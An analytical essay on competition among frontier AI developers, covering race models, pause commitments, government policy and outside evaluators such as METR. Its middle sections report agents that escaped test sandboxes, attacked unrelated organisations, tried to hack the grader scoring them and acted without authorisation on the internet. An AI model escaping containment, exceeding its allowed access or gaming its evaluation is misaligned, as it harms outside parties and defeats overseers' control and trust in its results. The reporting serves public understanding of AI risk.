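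Even this second kind of information sometimes backfires. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that can stop for good but cannot be sure their rival is rational enough to follow. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news makes it more attractive to wait for the other firm to stop first, which can destroy an agreement to stop together when trust is moderate. Stopping becomes attractive again only when news travels faster still. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to describe this kind of problem at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so."

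### Racing towards an expected loss

Developers may race even if they expect the result to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they put more of the industry's resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

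Joining an AI race can be rational even for a firm that expects to lose money by it. Suppose success is worth $1 trillion to the winner, a catastrophe would cost every firm $2 trillion whether or not it took part, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40%. On average, even the winner loses $200 billion. A firm that stays out while four others race has an expected loss of $800 billion. If it joins and has a 1 in 5 chance of winning, its expected loss falls to $680 billion. Joining is the better choice unless the extra competition pushes the chance of catastrophe above about 45%. As Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

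Gan tries to estimate how much racing affects the risk. In the scenario, three developers go through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on how much compute they put into research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

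The 18 months and the 75% risk at full speed are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that developers choose to go that fast. The calculation is more informative about causes. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of separating the causes, and the hazard externality accounts for the rest. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, competition's share falls to 44%.

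Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think one firm can slow the others by credibly committing to caution. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly in response, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to everyone. Both conclusions assume that rivals believe the commitment, which they would have little reason to do if the cautious firm could quietly resume racing.

### States and the security dilemma

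Competition between states can be worse than competition between companies, because no regulator or court has authority over states. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. They respond by arming themselves, which alarms the first state. All of them can end up poorer and in more danger, even if none wanted to attack.

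Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Frontier AI seems to meet the second condition. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws in an enemy's, and a data centre looks the same from a satellite whatever its owner uses it for. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers, since defenders can use it too.

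An ordinary arms race is dangerous mainly because the weapons might be used, but a race for AI adds the risk that a state loses control of its own system while developing it. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to allow more time for calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the government put speed first partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Teller's colleagues showed that such a disaster was very unlikely, but some worry remained until after the first test.

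RAND, an American research organisation, modelled how states weigh the advantage of reaching AGI first against the risks of war, misuse and loss of control when deciding whether to accelerate. The model suggests that their incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as equal players in such a race. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the United States hosts about seven times as much AI compute as China.

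A gap between states can raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile they are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is well behind its rival, or only moderately hostile to it, does not use a risky technology until it catches up. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind will gamble on the technology, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. A government that slows its rival without stopping it could therefore make the rival more reckless, which matters for the argument that the United States must not fall behind China.

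Rival states can sometimes avoid a race by making a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly like this: countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Such a pact needs no world government as long as both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. But compliance would be harder to check for AI, because inspectors can look for a uranium plant more easily than they can work out what thousands of chips are computing.

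### One winner, slow safety and careless customers

The bleakest results come from races with a single winner, and frontier AI has not had a single winner so far. Several developers sell models of similar strength, and open-weight models follow within months. A firm that falls slightly behind can catch up, so it has less reason to gamble. This could change, because a leader may keep several advantages listed in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). Its users supply data for improving its models, its customers find switching troublesome, and its best model can help build the next one. A race doesn't require a single winner, either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms keep earning profits indefinitely, and they still race if the risk is low enough.

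Safety work only sometimes slows a developer down. Some of the work that makes a model safer also makes it sell better, because nobody wants to buy a model that ignores instructions. Other precautions, such as months of tests for a rare disaster, earn a developer little or nothing. The race models are about precautions of the second kind.

Making precautions easier may not make a race much safer, though. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains work by Trager and others on the trade-off between safety and performance. If a breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance, a firm can keep the extra safety or push performance until the risk is as high as before. Economists call this risk compensation, and some drivers do it by driving less carefully when they get seat belts. The benefit is most reliable when firms are already building the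 most capable systems they can, because they can't trade the extra safety for performance. A breakthrough may therefore help more if the firms were careless to begin with.

Liability would make a firm pay for some of the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist will release a product at the right time for society if it pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If it earns $2 billion from a product that is worth another $3 billion to its customers, it receives 40% of the benefit and should pay for 40% of any harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait too long. With two firms, correct liability is not enough, because each may still release too early to get ahead of the other.

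A company also cannot pay more than it has. Liability can deter a company worth $1 trillion from risking a $10 billion accident, but a $50 trillion accident threatens it with nothing worse than bankruptcy. In Han and colleagues' model, the careless developer already bears the whole cost of its own disaster, yet carelessness can still spread because the prize for winning is so large.

Competition can also make firms more careful. Choi and colleagues find that a firm may postpone a release so that its rival tests the technology first. If both firms wait, they can delay longer than is good for them. This happens when testing before release is unreliable and the two firms' systems are similar, so that one firm's experience is a good guide for the other. But when the advantage of being first is large, similar systems make a premature race more likely, because a firm that finds its own system safe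 expects its rival's to be safe too.

Firms also have reason to be careful when customers demand reliability. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, imagines travel agencies that all build chatbots on one developer's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that makes its chatbot more reliable lowers its own costs and takes business from the others. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits.

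The developer in this model may still spend too little, because it cannot charge the agencies for the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy also limits the analysis to common errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophes. Customers notice bad advice about a booking and can go elsewhere, but they can't easily tell whether a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping somebody make a biological weapon, and the victims might never have been customers. Competition could therefore well make frontier AI more dangerous even if it makes chatbots more dependable.

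### Fewer competitors and more concentrated control

If rivalry causes the danger, one remedy is to have fewer rivals. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain so that they can pursue both safety and progress. But even fewer groups would then control the technology, which is unwelcome to anyone worried about domination.

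In the table of average risks, going from five teams to two at full enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%. A single team has no competitors, so it would choose full safety and the chance would fall to zero. Most of the benefit therefore comes only with monopoly, which leaves everyone else without an alternative. The model also understates the danger of a monopoly, because it assumes that nothing could make a disaster worth risking. A real monopolist might take chances to please its shareholders or to win a war.

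Lowering enmity can reduce the danger as much as removing teams. With five teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 brings the chance of disaster down to 67%, the same as removing three teams. Sharing the prize is one way to lower enmity. Suppose a winner that would otherwise leave its rival nothing promises in advance to hand over 40% of its gains. The rival then values losing at two-thirds of what it values winning, so enmity falls from 1 to a third. With a gap of 0.2 between two teams, the chance of disaster drops from 80% to 40%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that, before a clear leader has emerged, such promises can in theory guarantee full safety and still leave every firm better off. The firms would have to sign early, because a developer confident of winning has much less to gain from sharing.

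Google's stake in Anthropic probably lowers enmity too, but it ties two of the leading developers together. Agreements between developers raise a similar problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that rivals coordinate and collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Rivals can share research and still compete for customers, but an agreement to slow down restricts what they sell, as a cartel does. Even if every developer kept to the agreement, the group would choose the pace that suited its members. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out consumers' benefits and everyone else's losses.

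Openness might reduce the pressure to race without concentrating control. Gan considers what would happen if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. Nobody could get ahead by moving faster, so developers would slow down to the pace they would choose together. Real openness falls well short of this, because developers publish late and withhold some findings. Full openness would also give dangerous capabilities to people outside the race, who might have no interest in going slowly.

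A government could instead set one limit on how fast all developers may advance AI. Many firms would stay in business, but whoever set the limit would have a great deal of power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some promise in a cautious public project that would develop AI alongside private firms and so give them less reason to hurry. This would add a competitor, but it would also give the state its own frontier model. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why some people would find that alarming.

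The same trade-off appears between countries. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare a treaty against the spread of advanced AI, a system of mutual verification, and an international monopoly that would develop the technology for its members. They think it is too soon to say which is most feasible. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than the alternatives, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty to it. A small country would no longer have to fear that an American or Chinese developer was cutting corners to win, but it would depend on the monopoly's governors listening to small countries, because it would have no other supplier.

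## Have companies and governments put speed before safety?

Race models predict that a developer will cut precautions when a rival is close behind. Some decisions of 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction, while others slowed a company down to its own disadvantage. But in this industry a rival is always close behind, so a close rival doesn't show that competition caused a particular decision. One check is whether the company would have done the same if its nearest rival had been five years behind.

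In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Almost none of the companies acknowledged racing as a risk, although a panel of 272 experts had ranked it among the AI risks likely to do the most severe harm. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded at the time and talk about the race more openly.

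### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks that defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a third version without that commitment. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

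Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe.

Competition is more likely to have caused this decision than any other in these two years. Anthropic now thinks that pausing alone could do harm. That argument depends on having close rivals, because a developer five years ahead could stop for months and still set the pace. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are still moving, which is when this argument applies. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

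Anthropic resisted some of the pressure it faced that week by refusing to lift its restrictions on military use, at the risk of losing its government business. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also provides for a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review.

Other developers had already made their promises conditional. OpenAI reserved the right, in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warned in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling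 Policy has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the company kept in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

Conditions like these can lead one company after another to weaken its safeguards. If a company dropped a safeguard against helping people make weapons, OpenAI could relax its own part of the way under its 2025 terms. Google DeepMind could then cite both companies as a reason to relax its safeguard too. The industry's standards would fall even if nobody at the three companies wanted them to.

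### Rushed tests and escaped agents

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside testers were getting days to examine OpenAI's latest models, down from months. The newspaper linked this to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts may be right, since an automated test can do a week's manual work overnight but won't find a danger that nobody thought to test for.

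TechCrunch found in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model.

A much worse incident followed in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI models that use software to carry out tasks on their own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

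Amodei acknowledged incidents at Anthropic that were similar to OpenAI's but less severe. Hendrix lists cases in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on outside systems. Google has also disclosed an escape of this kind, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

The best evidence of haste is a set of emails described in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attacks, two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. A Chinese summary of the report, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that the employees saw no extra safeguards afterwards. It also reports more than a dozen incidents at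 OpenAI, including attempts to break into US government websites. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously, had slowed some of its research and knew it had to improve faster.

Competition may explain some of this carelessness. A company with rivals has more reason to release products quickly, and Joshua Saxe, an executive at an AI security firm, told the newspaper that OpenAI seemed keener on beating competitors than on protecting its own infrastructure. However, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that staff were complaining about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The chatbot race had not yet begun, so some of the carelessness must have had another cause.

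The escapes are weaker evidence than the emails for the theory that competition makes companies put speed before safety. Four companies with different practices had similar incidents, perhaps because all four were hurrying, or perhaps because nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably stay within their instructions. A monopolist might have had the same trouble with its agents, but it would have had less reason to tell worried employees that the tests couldn't wait.

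### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also paused work for safety reasons. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). On 20 September it began a broader pause, suspending training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October. An agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

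OpenAI used the time to change how it works. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds, and that a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

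Competition didn't prevent these pauses, which counts against the bleakest race models. But OpenAI paused in September because containment had failed, and a monopolist would probably have stopped too. The company also continued its commercial work. On 29 September, during the pause, it launched a large set of products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sam Altman postponed the company's flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions", while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Competition may have shortened the pause, since eleven days is little time to redesign a frontier developer's security, but OpenAI has not cited competition as a reason for resuming when it did.

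### Anthropic's essays and its delayed model

In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

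Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one, and asks why the industry should regulate itself at all. A speed limit for everyone would help the leader stay ahead. But a leader also has more room for caution than its pursuers, so the proposal is consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern about safety.

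Anthropic went further in November. In his second essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused model launches and would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors.

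Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates, in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

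The two descriptions are compatible, because a delay can cost a company sales without slowing its research much. But if Lifland's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic gave up very little of its technical lead, so the delay is weak evidence that it put safety ahead of its competitive position. It may be making larger sacrifices elsewhere. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

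The 14-day wait could achieve more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland still considers the plan too timid and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while negotiating a slowdown with China.

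In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also argues that competition can promote safety. Many recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

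Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one for speed and one for better safety practices, and drawing others into both. If its safety practices are still far from good enough, its rivals copy inadequate precautions and also go faster. Whether Anthropic's strategy makes the world safer depends on which race affects its rivals more. Amodei's evidence, which is mostly about recruitment, covers only the race for better practices.

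Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months before it delayed its model, so the delay was voluntary. This suggests that a company can remain cautious after dropping a promise to pause. But without that promise, nobody outside Anthropic can count on it to delay another model.

### Models kept from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their own software. It said the model's hacking ability was too great a leap for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports this. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some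 requests to a weaker model.

In September OpenAI too said it would not release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, 凤凰网 reports. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was already trying out that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated robot.

Holding back a product costs a company revenue, so these decisions are evidence of caution. They do much less to slow the race if the company keeps using the model for its own research. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) describes staff debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. It reports that both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

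### Two disputed cases

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and said talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

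The public evidence doesn't show what information the researchers passed on or what the policies allowed, so it doesn't settle who is right. The case is also poor evidence about competition. Competition could make a developer stricter about secrets, because it has more to lose from a leak when its rivals are months behind. But companies without close rivals also dismiss people for mishandling information, and some also dislike internal critics. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissals could make other employees more hesitant to raise concerns, and employees gave the warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

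On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's flotation, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, called the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the commitment Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

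In the November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the frontier makes the total risk lower than it would be without that company. Amodei adds that any company would be creating something dangerous if it built AI that makes its own successors without human involvement, and asks for a legal speed limit to prevent this. The critics have a point about the inconsistency, since Anthropic uses its models to help build better ones. But it is hard to name a frontier developer whose record in 2026 would meet the standard implied by the phrase "not a safe AI company". OpenAI's worst incident was more serious than Anthropic's, Meta and Google also had escapes, and all three are in the same race.

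Both sides accept that Anthropic is racing. Amodei thinks that if it stayed out, less careful companies would be left to develop the most advanced AI. The signatories can answer that every developer could say the same.

### The American government

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", and thought that winning would help with the risks. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. He also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won’t happen".

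Competition with China, the reason Trump gave for refusing a slowdown, may not have decided his position. Someone who thinks the dangers won't happen has no reason to slow down even if China is five years behind. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was divided and inactive. The rivalry probably made refusal easier to defend and any later change of mind harder.

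On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new official term for AI). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws, but for now it leaves the pace of development to the companies, several of which had just asked for help in slowing down.

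The administration has since moved slightly toward international cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei praises it for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His willingness to discuss guardrails with China suggests that the AI race is not all that matters to him.

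### Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary safety commitments that resembled those of Western developers (Scott Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). It is harder to tell how they have behaved since. Hendrix and the New York Times name no Chinese company among those that have disclosed intrusions by their agents. Chinese agents may have escaped less often, perhaps because they are less capable, or their developers may have disclosed less.

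Chinese developers' most visible choice has been to keep publishing open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM 5.3, the model that hacked Firefox. A published model can't be withdrawn, so race theory would explain this as a gamble by companies that are behind. But publishing is also a sensible way for a company to win users when it lacks the chips to serve them all, so the practice alone doesn't show that Chinese developers care less about safety.

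The Chinese government has begun to sound more worried about AI. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an explosion in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. These statements make it less certain that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down, though it is easier to issue a warning than to cancel a training run.

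The clearest prospect of slower Chinese AI development comes from US chip restrictions, not caution. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to American chips in overseas data centres. That would give American companies more room to slow down without losing their lead, if they and their government chose to.

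## What outside checks apply to AI developers?

Anthropic chose to delay its model, and OpenAI chose when to resume training. Under an outside check, someone other than the developer makes such decisions. The check's value depends on who can inspect the developer, who can stop it, and what happens if it refuses to comply.

People outside AI companies should probably have a say, because the people at risk are mostly not the people taking the risk. Economists call this moral hazard, since people tend to take bigger risks when others will bear the losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 272 experts who ranked racing among the most severe AI risks judged users and the general public to be the most exposed. They held developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for prevention.

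### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer mostly do so by invitation. METR, the non-profit at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with its dismissed researchers, has been invited more often than most. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

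METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out five days after that announcement, but METR had done the work under older terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It says that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Even so, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

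Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk.

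This is weak reassurance. The July models were safe because they weren't capable of much harm, and the next model will be more capable. If good training and close monitoring had kept the July models safe, the same methods might protect people from their successors.

Anthropic also left some examples out of the published version of its risk report. The internal version included them, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

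Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, including the findings that were unwelcome to the company. It allowed publication without cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR has generally agreed with Anthropic's conclusions more than with its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey that METR thought was weak evidence, partly because so few people took part. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

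In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended IPO filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it is unclear whether METR influenced it.

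Closer access has not solved the problem of secrecy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, unpaid, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions.

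Anthropic's reason is serious, since anyone who worries about a race should not want to give every competitor a faster method. But secrecy does more damage here than in accounting, where an auditor can keep a client's books private because accountants agree on how to add them up. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. So when Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

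Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties like these could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. In late 2025, METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, or about $15 million in total. OpenAI expected to spend that much on compute every two hours and forty minutes in 2026.

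Gyges is right about authority, but METR's published criticisms are evidence against the idea that it is too close to Anthropic to object. Outside scrutiny can also help before the evaluators have read anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the fourth of its agents' intrusions only after it came across overlooked records while gathering files for METR.

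### Government institutes

Britain has the best-funded government institute for testing frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests models by agreement with the developers, and it also publishes findings that embarrass them and sometimes the institute itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

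The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. It has far less money than Britain's institute and has had a much smaller staff. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. It too tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that refuses testing breaks no law.

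China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, so it has no single payroll to compare with the other two. But Chinese officials, unlike British and American ones, can require checks before a product is released. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register the model's details with the state before offering the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. The assessment is largely about politically unacceptable content, so it may do little to catch a model that could help someone build a weapon. Still, it shows that a government can insist on such checks without bringing the industry to a halt.

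### State and European law

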